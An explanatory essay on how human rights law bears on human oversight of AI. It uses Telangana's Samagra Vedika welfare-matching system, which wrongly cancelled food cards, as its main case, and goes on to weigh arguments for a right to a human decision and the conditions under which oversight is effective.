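# Human rights and human oversight in the governance of artificial intelligence

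## Background: human rights law and the forms of human oversight

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means the arrangements that let people monitor an AI system, understand its outputs, and correct, override or stop it. Governments and international bodies increasingly demand it on human rights grounds. Human rights are entitlements, such as privacy, equal treatment and social security, that international law gives every person and that states have the main duty to honour. The connection between oversight and human rights is clearest when a public authority uses software to help make decisions about people's livelihoods.

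### A refused food card

Bismillah Bee, a 67-year-old widow in Hyderabad, the capital of the Indian state of Telangana, peels garlic for a living and shares three rooms with twelve relatives. Her family had a card that let them buy rice at one rupee a kilogram, instead of the market price of about 40. The state cancelled the card in 2016, left her renewal application undecided for four years and refused it in 2021, wrongly claiming that the family owned a car. *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024), an investigation by Al Jazeera and the Pulitzer Center, an American journalism non-profit, found that a computer system called Samagra Vedika had confused her husband Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali.

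Software of this kind is prone to such mistakes. Government departments spell the same name in different ways, so an exact search across their databases would miss many people. Samagra Vedika instead uses entity resolution, which Amnesty International (2024) describes in three steps. The software first cleans the records and discards pairs that plainly do not match. It then scores how likely the two records in each remaining pair are to belong to one person. Finally, it groups the records that it attributes to the same person. If the resulting profile breaks a rule of the food scheme, such as the rule that the family may not own a four-wheeled vehicle, the system tags the applicant as ineligible. In that case, the official sees the family's ownership of a car presented as fact, although the software only estimated that the vehicle record belonged to them.

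A private company, Posidex Technologies, supplies the system. The state refused to release the source code, arguing that the company had rights over it. Amnesty International had to abandon a full audit because it lacked access.

### Treaties, resolutions and recommendations

Whether Telangana violated Bee's legal rights depends first on India's treaty commitments. A treaty binds the states that ratify it or accede to it. According to the Universal Rights Group, a think tank, a state that joins must bring its legislation into line with the treaty, but it can exempt itself from a particular article by entering an admissible reservation. India has been a party to the United Nations' two general human rights treaties since 1979. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights recognises the right to social security. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights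 protects privacy and entitles people to an effective remedy, meaning that someone with authority must examine a violation and put it right. Telangana's officials act on India's behalf under both treaties.

A treaty can bind a state and still be of little use to a claimant in that state's courts. The United Kingdom, for example, has a duty under international law to apply the treaty right to social security, but domestic judges have no power to enforce it. *Welfare and Human Rights*, an advice page that the charity the British Institute of Human Rights updated in May 2026, says that the right is not enforceable in the United Kingdom, but goes too far in concluding that the government need not apply it.

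Resolutions and recommendations are weaker. Bodies such as the UN General Assembly and the UN Human Rights Council adopt resolutions by vote or by consensus. A resolution records what governments could agree on, and the body can use it to commission studies or endorse standards. It does not bind states, with few exceptions, mainly decisions of the Security Council. A recommendation is advice from an international organisation to its members. Lawyers call such texts soft law.

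Soft law, which is not legally binding, sometimes develops into binding law. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was not binding when the General Assembly adopted it in 1948. Two Covenants later turned its contents into treaty law, but they entered into force only in 1976. In *Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights*, Shany (2025) recommends starting with soft law for AI as well, arguing that existing rights are too general to guide the people who build and use AI systems.

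### Who owes what

Under human rights law, a state must respect, protect and fulfil each right. To respect a right is to refrain from interfering with it. When Telangana's officials withheld the card, the state itself interfered with Bee's right to social security, even if a machine had prompted them. To protect a right is to guard people against abuse by others, including companies, through laws, investigation, punishment and redress. A state is responsible if it fails to take appropriate steps of this kind, though not for everything a company does. To fulfil a right is to take positive measures to make it real, which here means funding a food scheme and running offices where entitled people can get a card. How much a state must provide depends partly on what it can afford, but poverty does not excuse discrimination in what it does provide.

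A state has the same obligations when it buys the software from a company. Under the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), 31 principles that the Human Rights Council endorsed that June, states keep their obligations when they hand a service to a private firm. Principle 5 says they should ensure that they can effectively oversee the firm, with independent monitoring. Telangana's refusal to open the code, out of deference to its supplier, is hard to reconcile with that principle. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025) applies the principles to AI and separates the state's roles as regulator, buyer and user. It also supports being strict with the state as user, because people can seldom choose to do without public services, whereas a dissatisfied customer can often leave a business.

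Under the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies have a responsibility to respect human rights. They should avoid infringing those rights and should address any harm they are involved in, whatever their size and whether or not the government meets its own obligations. The Guiding Principles use the word "responsibility" deliberately, because they create no new obligations in international law and leave the legal liability of companies largely to national law. In practice, the responsibility centers on human rights due diligence, a continuing process in which a company assesses how its business may harm people's rights, acts on the findings, tracks the results and reports on them.

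For a supplier like Posidex, due diligence would mean estimating before the sale how often the software would match the wrong people, and which people, and asking cardholders how a wrong match would affect them. Once the system was running, the supplier would count the wrong matches and help remedy the harm. It is not publicly known whether Posidex did any of this. The company declined the reporters' request for an interview and had not answered Amnesty International's letter when the organisation published.

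Shany considers it a major challenge to apply human rights law to companies, because states designed that law mainly to regulate themselves. Several large AI companies have human rights policies too general to specify which rights apply to which product. When many firms contribute to one system, a victim may also struggle to find any person responsible for the result, which makes a remedy harder to obtain.

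### When a state may restrict a right

A few rights, such as freedom from torture and from slavery, allow no exceptions. A state may restrict most others if it can show that the restriction has a basis in law that people could know in advance, serves a legitimate aim, is necessary because no milder measure would achieve that aim, and is proportionate, so that the harm to the person does not outweigh the gain. The test was developed for liberties such as privacy and free speech, but cuts to social security raise similar questions about whether the state had a reasonable justification, seriously considered alternatives, consulted the people affected and allowed an independent review.

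Bee's case largely passes the first two parts. Telangana's food security rules exclude families with a four-wheeled vehicle, so there is a legal basis for refusing a family that has one. But Samagra Vedika also draws on up to 30 government databases. This interference with privacy needs its own legal basis, which a rule about who may buy cheap rice does not provide. The aim is legitimate, because India's welfare schemes have long lost money to corrupt officials and false claims.

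The state's position is weaker on necessity. Jayesh Ranjan, the senior official in Telangana's information technology department, told the Pulitzer Center's reporters that the older system of in-person checks relied on officials' discretion and led to corruption. That is a fair reason to want a second check on officials, but a poor one for letting an unverified match settle an application when a home visit would have exposed the mistake. Bee, with help from a local non-profit, used the registration number to trace the car's real owner.

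On proportionality, the state saved a small subsidy, while the family faced a bill of about 480 rupees instead of 12 for twelve kilograms of rice, during a pandemic and the husband's last illness. David Nolan, a researcher at Amnesty International, told the same reporters that the cost of the software makes such outcomes more likely, because a government that has to justify the expense by finding fraud will tend to accept more false matches to miss fewer cheats.

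A Dutch court held that the legislation behind SyRI, a system for detecting benefit fraud, breached the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. According to *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making*, a report by the British law reform charity JUSTICE, the court objected to insufficient safeguards and a serious lack of transparency about how the system worked.

### Where people enter the decision

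Human oversight can come before a decision, during the system's operation, or afterwards. A human in the loop must act before each decision takes effect, as officials did in Telangana's procedure for food cards. They had to consult Samagra Vedika before deciding on an application, and could either follow it or give reasons and evidence for departing from it. The overseer, the person responsible for checking the system's output, therefore had the power to save Bee's card. But disagreeing with the system took much more work than agreeing with it. Officials may also have been prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when there is good reason to doubt it.

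*We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm*, an account by the legal campaign group Foxglove, describes how software at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions gives each claimant a risk score and a caseworker then reviews every case without seeing the score. Caseworkers cannot defer to a score they do not see, but the referral itself may still make them suspicious.

It is less certain that a human was in the loop when Telangana cancelled existing cards. According to The News Minute, an Indian news site, counsel for the excluded families told the Supreme Court that a computer algorithm had cancelled the cards. If so, an official checked new applications, but existing cards were cancelled without anyone deciding each case.

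With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. In Telangana, software would cancel cards on its own while an official monitored the totals, ready to halt the run if, say, recorded car ownership in a poor district jumped overnight. The official might notice a flood of false matches but would probably miss one rickshaw puller wrongly listed as a car owner because of a common name.

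Human review takes place after the decision, usually at the request of the person affected. When Bee presented her evidence about the car, officials conceded that the algorithm had erred but refused her again, saying that her family's income was too high. The Pulitzer Center investigation found that it was not. A review that corrects an algorithm's error but introduces a human one is not an effective remedy. Bee also had to prove her case throughout.

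Institutional oversight is supervision by bodies such as regulators, auditors, courts and parliaments. In this case, it began when the activist S Q Masood filed a public interest petition over 1.9 million cancelled cards. The Telangana High Court dismissed the petition. On appeal, in *S Q Masood vs State Of Telangana* (2022), the Supreme Court of India directed the state to conduct field verification of all the cancelled cards and required its most senior civil servant to explain on affidavit what checks had preceded the cancellations. The order is a few paragraphs long and does not mention an algorithm.

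Nearly 492,000 people applied for verification. By July 2022 the state had processed 205,734 of the applications and approved 15,471, or 7.5 per cent. The government had earlier said that vehicles and houses were wrongly attributed in under 5 per cent of cases. The 7.5 per cent figure is a different measure, because it covers only people who applied, some of whom may have lost their cards for reasons unrelated to the software. It may also be too low, since the administration was reviewing its own refusals, and Bee's experience shows that a wrongful refusal can remain in place after a review. She was still waiting for a card in January 2024. South First, another Indian news outlet, later reported that Telangana was using the same system to issue new cards.

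### From ethics guidelines to law

The demand for human oversight of AI spread first through non-binding texts, although the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, already gave people some claim to human intervention in automated decisions. An expert group of the European Commission included human oversight in its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI in 2019, and governments adopted related language in the OECD AI Principles that year and in UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in 2021. Binding instruments followed in 2024 with the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, and South Korea's AI Framework Act took effect in January 2026. At the UN, the General Assembly adopted resolution 78/265 in March 2024, and the Human Rights Council adopted its own resolution in 2026.

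As the demand for human oversight became law, UN experts and others became more explicit about its limits. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights warned in 2025 that automated decisions can do more harm without human oversight, and that some are undesirable even with it. The South Centre's *Input for the Human Rights Council Advisory Committee* (2026), a submission from an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, insists that decisions affecting fundamental rights remain with humans, which comes close to claiming a right to a human decision. Yet it calls oversight mechanisms and public registers of algorithms "necessary but not sufficient". The South Centre argues that when a vendor controls the software, the public body that has to answer for the outcome gradually loses authority. It therefore wants governments to award contracts only for systems that outsiders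 can audit, and to make vendors liable for the administrative decisions their products produce.

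## Why human rights law is said to require human oversight

No major human rights treaty written before AI mentions human oversight. The European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR) dates from 1950 and the two UN Covenants from 1966, when only people could be judges or benefits officers, so there was no need to require that they be human. Anyone who claims that human rights law requires human oversight of AI has to derive the requirement from rights the treaties contain or argue for a new right.

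These routes lead to two different claims. The first is that oversight protects other rights, because without people to check and correct them, AI systems will wrongly refuse benefits, discriminate and intrude on private life. The second is that people have a free-standing right to a human decision, so a state wrongs someone by leaving an important decision to a machine even if the machine decides correctly. As long as machines err more often than officials, both claims support much the same policies. Once machines are more accurate, the first claim can favour letting them decide, while the second still requires a human decision.

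### From existing rights to oversight

The most direct argument starts from the right to an effective remedy, in article 2(3) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR) and article 13 of the ECHR.

- Premise: some authority must examine every credible complaint of a violation.
- Premise: an automated system cannot examine a complaint about itself, because it will process the same faulty data in the same way.
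- Conclusion: someone outside the system must be able to reopen its decisions and reverse them.

In Telangana, running the match again would have confused Bee's husband with the same car owner. It is less clear that the reviewer must be human, since a separate program with better data might catch some mistakes. But a state that relied on such a program would have to show that the program can handle complaints its designers did not foresee. The argument therefore supports human review after a decision, but not a human in the loop beforehand.

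Article 14 of the ICCPR and article 6 of the ECHR, on fair hearings, cover criminal charges and disputes over civil rights and obligations.

- Premise: in such cases everyone is entitled to a fair hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal.
- Premise: a hearing needs somebody who can take in what the parties say, weigh it and give reasons.
- Conclusion: a human must decide these cases, or be able to rehear them.

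Farooqui (2026), in *A Procedural Right to a Human Judge*, starts from the long tradition of entrusting disputes to human judges. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) argues against a general right of that kind but accepts that it is hard to make sense of a hearing without a person who listens to or reads the arguments. That person need not be involved from the start, however. In *Öztürk v. Germany* (1984), the European Court of Human Rights treated a fine for a minor traffic offence as a criminal charge but allowed an administrative authority to impose it, as long as the driver could then go to a tribunal.

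Software can now do part of a tribunal's work. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in the US state of Nevada to have AI draft rulings on unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and documents. A human referee would sign or revise each draft, and the work would take five minutes instead of three hours. Such a system can produce reasons, but a referee with five minutes may only check that the draft reads well instead of weighing the evidence.

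A further argument rests on non-discrimination (ICCPR article 26, ECHR article 14) and privacy (ICCPR article 17, ECHR article 8).

- Premise: the state must not discriminate, or interfere arbitrarily with anyone's private or family life.
- Premise: an AI system can do both without any official intending it, for instance by treating a postcode as a stand-in for ethnicity, or by inferring sensitive facts from harmless-looking records.
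- Conclusion: the state must have people who can detect this and stop it.

An overseer who sees one file at a time will rarely detect discrimination, because it shows up in the pattern of thousands of decisions. The risk of discrimination is therefore a better argument for auditors and regulators than for a person overseeing each machine. It also calls for human judgement before the system runs. Huq reports that studies of bail algorithms show the common measures of false positives cannot all be equal across groups at once, so someone has to choose which inequality to accept.

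All of these arguments treat oversight as a means. The argument from dignity leads to the free-standing right.

- Premise: human rights law protects human dignity, which forbids treating people as mere objects.
- Premise: a machine that decides someone's fate from data points and group averages cannot regard that person as anything more.
- Conclusion: decisions that weigh heavily on people's lives belong with humans.

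*Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) applies this reasoning to credit, health care, employment, criminal justice and essential services, and proposes that humans keep the final say in these areas, or at least the power to review decisions. This has little basis in treaty law. Article 7 of the ICCPR bans inhuman and degrading treatment, but Shany notes that lawyers have not so far interpreted it as a right to be treated by humans.

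The last argument concerns responsibility.

- Premise: a right is secure only if someone has to answer for violating it.
- Premise: a machine cannot pay compensation, stand trial or resign.
- Conclusion: a person with the power to change the decision must stand behind it.

Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, describe "moral outsourcing", in which developers and institutions deflect blame by speaking as if the software had acted. But they also warn that an overseer without training, competence or authority could be worse than none, by giving the system false legitimacy. That warning weakens the argument that someone must approve each decision because someone must answer for it. The state already answers for its decisions under international law, and a minister or agency head can carry that responsibility. Having a junior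 clerk sign every output may only give those officials someone to blame.

### If the machine is more accurate

Suppose, using invented figures, that officials wrongly decide 8 per cent of 10,000 benefit applications and that software wrongly decides 3 per cent. Replacing the officials with the software cuts the errors from 800 to 300. If an overseer then rechecks every decision, corrects a third of the software's errors and mistakenly overturns 2 per cent of its correct decisions, the overseer removes 100 errors and adds 194. That leaves 394 errors, which is fewer than the officials made but more than the software made alone.

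In general, if the machine's error rate is *e*, and the overseer overturns a share *c* of wrong decisions and a share *w* of right ones, checking reduces errors only when

*c* × *e* > *w* × (1 − *e*).

For oversight to reduce errors overall, a more accurate machine needs an overseer who is better at telling wrong decisions from right ones. If the machine's error rate is 10 per cent, the overseer must be more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one. If it is 3 per cent, the overseer must be more than 32 times as likely to do so.

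If oversight is only a means of protecting other rights, an overseer who falls short of that ratio should not recheck every case, and a state that requires such rechecking will refuse benefits to people who qualify. Somebody would still have to check that the error rate is 3 per cent, that it stays there, and that it is not 30 per cent for one minority. People also need a way to appeal, because mistakes are likely to be more common among contested decisions than among all decisions. If a quarter of the contested decisions were wrong, the required ratio would fall to three, and the same overseer would do far more good than harm.

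A free-standing right to a human decision still applies as machines improve, but exercising it means giving up more accuracy. How much is lost depends on the form of the right. *The right to human decision* distinguishes a right to contest an AI decision before a human, a right to opt out and have a human decide, and a right to exclude machines entirely from some kinds of decision. Someone who opts out accepts a higher risk of error mainly for themselves, whereas excluding machines imposes that risk on everyone, including people who would prefer the more accurate machine.

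*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares a human in the loop to a gate and a human on the loop to a switch. If oversight is a means of preventing violations, a state can use whichever arrangement prevents more of them. A strict right to a human decision requires a human in the loop. But a compulsory signature meets that requirement however routine it is, so Nevada's referee could formally satisfy the right without giving the claimant any of the attention owed under the dignity argument.

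### Shany's case for AI-specific rights

Shany argues that these derivations leave gaps. Existing law gives some support for human involvement in legal proceedings and in humiliating situations, but little for a patient or welfare claimant who simply wants to deal with a person. Shany proposes a bill of rights to fill such gaps, with seven rights: access to AI systems, protection of privacy, freedom from algorithmic bias and unfairness, transparency and explainability, freedom from manipulation, human decision and human-to-human interaction, and accountability for harm.

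The right to a human decision would cover matters such as immigration status, welfare, jobs, credit and medical treatment, but not the contents of a social media feed. It would extend to recommendations that officials routinely follow, since institutions could otherwise avoid it by having an official approve whatever the AI recommends. The right to human interaction would cover relationships such as those between teacher and student or doctor and patient. An AI system could comply with either right if it had effective human oversight, or an accessible appeal to a human who can really reconsider the case.

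Both rights could be restricted under the usual test for limiting a right, and Shany accepts automated tax calculations and parking tickets if people can appeal effectively. A person's consent would not always be enough to hand a decision to a machine. Shany would still keep humans closely involved in criminal cases and life-and-death medical decisions, because society has its own interest in human involvement.

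More accurate AI would put two of the seven rights in tension. The right of access reflects the fact that people may have good reason to insist on an AI system that outperforms humans, for example in medicine. Shany would mostly let the individual choose, and would respect a clear preference for the machine where safeguards exist. This works for a patient choosing a diagnosis, but less well where two people with opposed interests face the same decision, as parents and children sometimes do.

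Shany concedes serious obstacles. Many human rights specialists fear "rights inflation", in which each new right dilutes the rest. Announcing a gap in the law can also hurt people who are trying to use the existing law. In four expert consultations that Shany held, most participants found AI-specific standards useful in principle. They disagreed about whether a new bill was essential, and some preferred to let judges and scholars develop the law gradually. Participants broadly agreed that a global treaty is unlikely and that states would probably weaken any treaty they did adopt.

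Shany objects to the gradual route on the grounds that judges who stretch old rights provoke a backlash and produce "mega-rights", such as privacy, with no clear limits. New rights would have more legitimacy if representative bodies wrote them. This is a fair point, but it fits poorly with the soft-law route that Shany recommends, since professional associations and academic institutions could adopt such a text without involving voters.

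### Huq's alternative: a well-calibrated machine

Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asks whether people should have a right to a human decision when the state uses machine learning to distribute benefits or to coerce. People already take part in every machine decision, because engineers choose the goal, the training data and the factors that count. Huq therefore reasons that the right is meaningful only if it guarantees human judgement after the machine has classified a particular person.

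The most tempting case for such a right is that of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. She got justice because one conscientious person looked into her case. Huq replies that a mistake does not by itself prove that someone was wronged. Criminal courts, for example, convict on proof beyond reasonable doubt, knowing that they will sometimes convict the innocent. In Huq's view, the state owes Taylor a sound system, and adding human review may make the system worse. Huq cites studies in which probation officers who overrode a risk assessment tool made its predictions less accurate.

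Huq also rejects a narrower right that only people who received an adverse decision could use. Undeserving applicants will appeal along with people like Taylor, and wealth or education may be a better predictor than merit of who appeals. Every undeserved success does harm, for example by denying a benefit to a needier person.

The strength of this objection depends on how well appeals separate wrongful refusals from correct ones. If Telangana's approval rate of 7.5 per cent on verification were the true share of mistakes, the overseer would have to be about 12 times as likely to overturn a wrong refusal as a right one, which is demanding but much easier than 32 times. *AllotNet* (2026), a paper on a model for allocating humanitarian aid, avoids the sorting problem in a different way. The system may queue households for review but "may not reject anyone on its own", so a human looks at every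 proposed refusal, whether or not the household knows how to complain. The remaining weakness is that nobody has to check for aid granted by mistake, which matters when aid is scarce.

Huq adds that where the law sets fixed criteria, a human reviewer will often have nothing to consider, because no unexpected fact could change the result. Bee's case counts against this, because the rule about cars was fixed and the dispute was over whether her family had one.

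Huq tentatively proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", enforceable in court, in place of a right to a human decision. At a minimum, the tool must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the industry's common standards of performance. It must also respect due process, privacy and equality, though Huq leaves the details for later work. The proposal replaces case-by-case review with institutional oversight through audits and systematic testing. Huq would also keep machines away from decisions that have an ethical component or no measurable outcome to predict. Huq set these limits for the prediction tools of 2020. Language models can now draft reasoned rulings, so technical incapacity is a weaker reason to keep humans in ethical decisions, and the argument for keeping them depends more on dignity and responsibility.

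Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, dispute the premise that human decisions are so flawed that machines must be an improvement. They argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, which a comparison of error rates leaves out. Huq answers that human attention can itself be degrading. A welfare claimant may have to expose personal failings to a powerful stranger who is rushed or prejudiced, and might prefer a machine that does not judge. The preference for a human may also be temporary. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) takes up Huq's argument and suggests that the public may in time call for decisions by AI.

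Both sides are probably right about some claimants, which favours letting people choose. Human decisions can also treat people as objects. In 2006 the German Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the state shoot down a hijacked aircraft, because the law treated those on board as objects, even though a human would have made the decision. The ruling does support the dignity argument in one respect, since a better total outcome did not settle what the state could do to the people on the plane.

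The reply based on accountability is stronger. Huq's right protects Taylor only if someone can show that the system is badly calibrated, and a refused applicant cannot do that alone. It is far easier for a garlic peeler to prove that her husband does not own a car than to prove that software mismatches too many records, especially when the state withholds the code. Huq accepts that individual reviews may help uncover systemic faults. In Telangana, complaints from excluded families were one of the few ways to discover that anything was wrong. A right to a well-calibrated machine therefore needs individual review, at least until independent auditors have real access to the system.

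### A parking fine and the removal of a child

Two hypothetical cases illustrate how the arguments apply. In the first, a camera reads a number plate and software issues a parking fine. In the second, software scores the danger to a child, and the score determines whether the state takes the child from the family.

| Argument | Parking fine | Removal of a child |
|---|---|---|
| Effective remedy | Human review on request | Rapid human review, because delay harms the family |
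| Fair hearing | Access to a tribunal afterwards | A human decision beforehand, except in an emergency |
| Non-discrimination | Audits of where and whom the system fines | Audits of whether scores run higher for poor or minority families |
| Privacy and family life | Limits on keeping records of drivers' movements | A human judgement on whether removal is necessary and proportionate |
| Dignity | Little support for oversight | A human decision, and human contact with the family |
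| Responsibility | An agency that answers for all its fines | A named person who answers for this decision |

Every argument except the one from dignity supports some oversight in both cases. Few drivers feel degraded because no official looked at their number plate, and a machine may spare them a dispute with a traffic warden. For the fine, the other arguments require only a working appeal and supervision of the agency, not a person to approve each ticket.

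When a child may be separated from their parents, several of them call for a human to be involved before the decision takes effect, because a later ruling cannot restore the months spent apart. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child (1989) is also more specific than the general treaties. Article 9 allows separation against the parents' will only when competent authorities, subject to judicial review, find it necessary for the child's best interests, and it entitles the people concerned to take part and make their views known. A parent may want to explain that their circumstances have changed, and Huq notes public concern that risk scores for child abuse ignore a person's efforts to change their life.

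Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, finds it puzzling that lawmakers insist on a human most firmly where the stakes are highest, despite significant evidence that automation works well in high-stakes fields such as health care and transport. If oversight is only a means, high stakes are a reason to use whichever decision-maker makes fewer mistakes, but that requires knowing which one does. With a parking fine, a photograph usually shows where the car stood. In child protection, the authorities may learn that they left a child in danger, but when they remove a child they never find out what would have happened at home, so they mostly have to guess how often removal was a mistake. This makes it very hard to test a claim that software outperforms social workers at this decision, and Huq's own condition of a measurable outcome would probably rule the software out as the decision-maker.

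## What a human overseer must be able to do

Requiring a human to decide whether the state takes a child from its parents protects the family only if that person can overrule the software's score when it is wrong. To correct such an error, the overseer must receive the relevant information, notice that something is wrong, judge the problem correctly, have the authority and time to act, and take an action that works.

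### Five steps from information to effect

When an AI tool searches head scans for bleeding, the radiologist reviewing its findings needs to see the scan, because they can't check a probability score without it. Overseers often lack this kind of information. During the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, the control room had no direct reading of the cooling water in the steam generators. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how the operators inferred the level from another tank, which stayed full, and shut off the emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water.

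Overseers can still miss information on a screen, especially when nearly every output is right and their attention fades. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, discuss "approval fatigue", which occurs when AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, ask for permission so often that users stop paying attention to what they approve. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that relying on AI erodes the skills needed to check it, so an overseer may be worse at the job after a year than in the first month. Their evidence on agents is early, but research on older kinds of automation points to similar effects.

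An overseer who notices a problem may misjudge it. The pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, received many warnings. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot handed over control, and one pilot raised the nose until the wings stalled. According to Elish, the plane's angle then became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the reading became valid and the warning came back.

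Seeing the machine's answer first can lead an overseer to misjudge a case. Someone who reads a high risk score before the file tends to look for evidence that fits it. An organisation can reduce this bias by showing the score only after the overseer has formed a view, or by never showing it, as Britain's welfare department does with its caseworkers.

The fourth step requires authority and time. A radiologist who may comment on the AI's report but not amend it lacks the authority, and a split second to press the override button is too little time. Even when an overseer has both, the action may fail because the stop button does not work or the organisation ignores the correction. For example, Bismillah Bee got officials in Telangana to accept that her family had no car, but they still refused her the food card.

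Small weaknesses at each step compound. If an overseer had an 83 per cent chance of completing each of the five steps after completing the previous ones, they would correct only about 39 per cent of errors. Perfecting one step, perhaps with a better screen, would raise that to 47 per cent.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the overseer instead of the sequence of events. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and hold that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions are met:

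- **Causal power:** the overseer can make a real difference to the system or to its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** the overseer knows enough about the situation, including what could go wrong, which interventions are available and what each would do.
- **Self-control:** the overseer can choose any available course of action and carry it through. Exhaustion can destroy this, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
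- **Fitting intentions:** the overseer wants to reduce the risks, while giving due weight to other people's interests.

The first condition, causal power, rules out what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does nothing. An option with serious drawbacks still counts as real, so a worker who can halt a whole production line has causal power even if the halt would be very unwelcome.

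Whether overseers use their power to override a system still depends on how much work it takes. Sterz and colleagues point out that an overseer who has to file a report after every override may let a bad output stand, and they class this as a problem of intentions. Telangana's officials likewise had to give reasons and evidence only when they disagreed with the software. Asking them for reasons when they agreed as well would probably help more than replacing them with more conscientious people.

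The fourth condition also covers overseers who could complete all five steps and still do harm. A racist who supervises a university admissions system could use the override to rank applicants of colour lower. Conflicts between two legitimate duties are probably more common. A personnel manager may have to correct unfair rankings and also invite only the best candidates, but can correct the unfairness only by inviting people the software ranked lower. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, a 2025 study that used workshops to design oversight jobs, concluded that satisfying work can encourage the right intentions, though it cannot prevent conflicts of interest or ill will.

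Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility. If so, it is wrong to blame an overseer who lacked any of them. *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on supervising drones, found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a crash. This suggests that people notice when their role is only nominal, though their feelings don't establish who is responsible.

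The definition is vague on purpose. A factory robot may need a stop button, whereas an admissions committee may need only the freedom to disregard the software's advice. This flexibility leaves open how much knowledge or power is enough to meet the four conditions, which a regulator or a court would need to know.

### What the 2026 framework adds

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) turns these conditions into a working process. Overseers monitor the system, assess the risk, decide what to do and intervene, then watch the effects and begin again. The framework's preconditions for success closely match the five steps from information to effect, so an organisation can use them to find where its oversight fails.

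The framework also measures effectiveness by how much oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. An overseer with power, knowledge, self-control and good intentions might still miss a subtle fault, and only a measure of results would reveal that. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels of ambition. At the lowest, a person takes over when the AI fails. At the next, the person detects and corrects bad outputs. At the highest, the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

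Oversight can also be divided into layers. In the hospital, the radiologist corrects individual reports in real time. Developers or safety officers watch for trends, such as falling accuracy, and can have the tool retrained. Compliance staff enforce legal and contractual duties. These layers matter for human rights because discrimination is rarely visible in a single case. Someone with the combined figures could discover that the tool misses bleeding more often in one ethnic group, but may have no way to help the patient currently being examined.

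Gaube and colleagues offer a template for documenting these requirements, and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the work to the other. This finding is useful, but it does not show that filling in the template helps overseers catch more errors. Langer, Lazar and Baum, in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe the difficulty of testing oversight: checklists are simple but may be ineffective, while tests with real people take a lot of resources and have to cover many settings.

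### Signing every case or watching with the power to stop

The difference between what Baum and Laux call a gate (a human in the loop) and a switch (a human on the loop) is what happens when the person does nothing. A gate produces no decision without the person's approval, so the person is a necessary part of the decision. With a switch, the decision goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a certain period, so the person can only correct it.

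Baum and Laux use "human oversight" more narrowly than most policy documents do. They define an overseer as someone on the loop who is systematically prepared to monitor the system and able to intervene to reduce its risks substantially. An official who clicks "approve" on everything does not meet this definition, even though each decision requires their approval. Baum and Laux conclude that well-prepared monitoring may protect people better than a formal sign-off.

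A common view is that riskier systems need closer human involvement. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025), for example, recommends a human on the loop for low-risk systems and a human in the loop for medium- or high-risk ones. Baum and Laux would reply that whether the human is in or on the loop is a poor guide to how much protection they provide. Someone who has to keep the process running may also lose the critical distance needed to question it.

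Their argument is conceptual, however, and it compares good monitoring with poor sign-off. If the overseer is absent or distracted, a decision that needs a signature tends to wait, whereas one that is only monitored goes ahead. This is a good reason to require a signature before the state removes a child from their family, but a weaker reason to require one for a benefit payment that an official can correct the following week.

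Often the only person available has to do both jobs. Baum and Laux suggest adding an independent overseer who looks for patterns across many cases, and designing the system to show when the first person's judgement departs from an independent benchmark. They also count setting limits in advance as a form of human control. For example, a person can't veto a car's emergency braking in time but can adjust beforehand how readily the car brakes.

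### When checking adds errors

As the example of benefit applications showed, an overseer can add more errors than checking removes. Let *e* again be the system's error rate, and let *d* and *f* replace the earlier *c* and *w* as the shares of wrong and correct outputs that the overseer overturns. The final error rate is

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*.

The first term counts the errors the overseer leaves in place, and the second counts those the overseer introduces. The numbers in the table are illustrative.

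| Situation | *e* | *d* | *f* | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No oversight | 5% | 0% | 0% | 5.0% |
| Careful overseer | 5% | 40% | 2% | 4.9% |
| Overseer who overturns more correct outputs | 5% | 40% | 4% | 6.8% |
| Overseer who is more suspicious of everything | 5% | 60% | 4% | 5.8% |
| Careful overseer, more accurate system | 2% | 40% | 2% | 3.2% |

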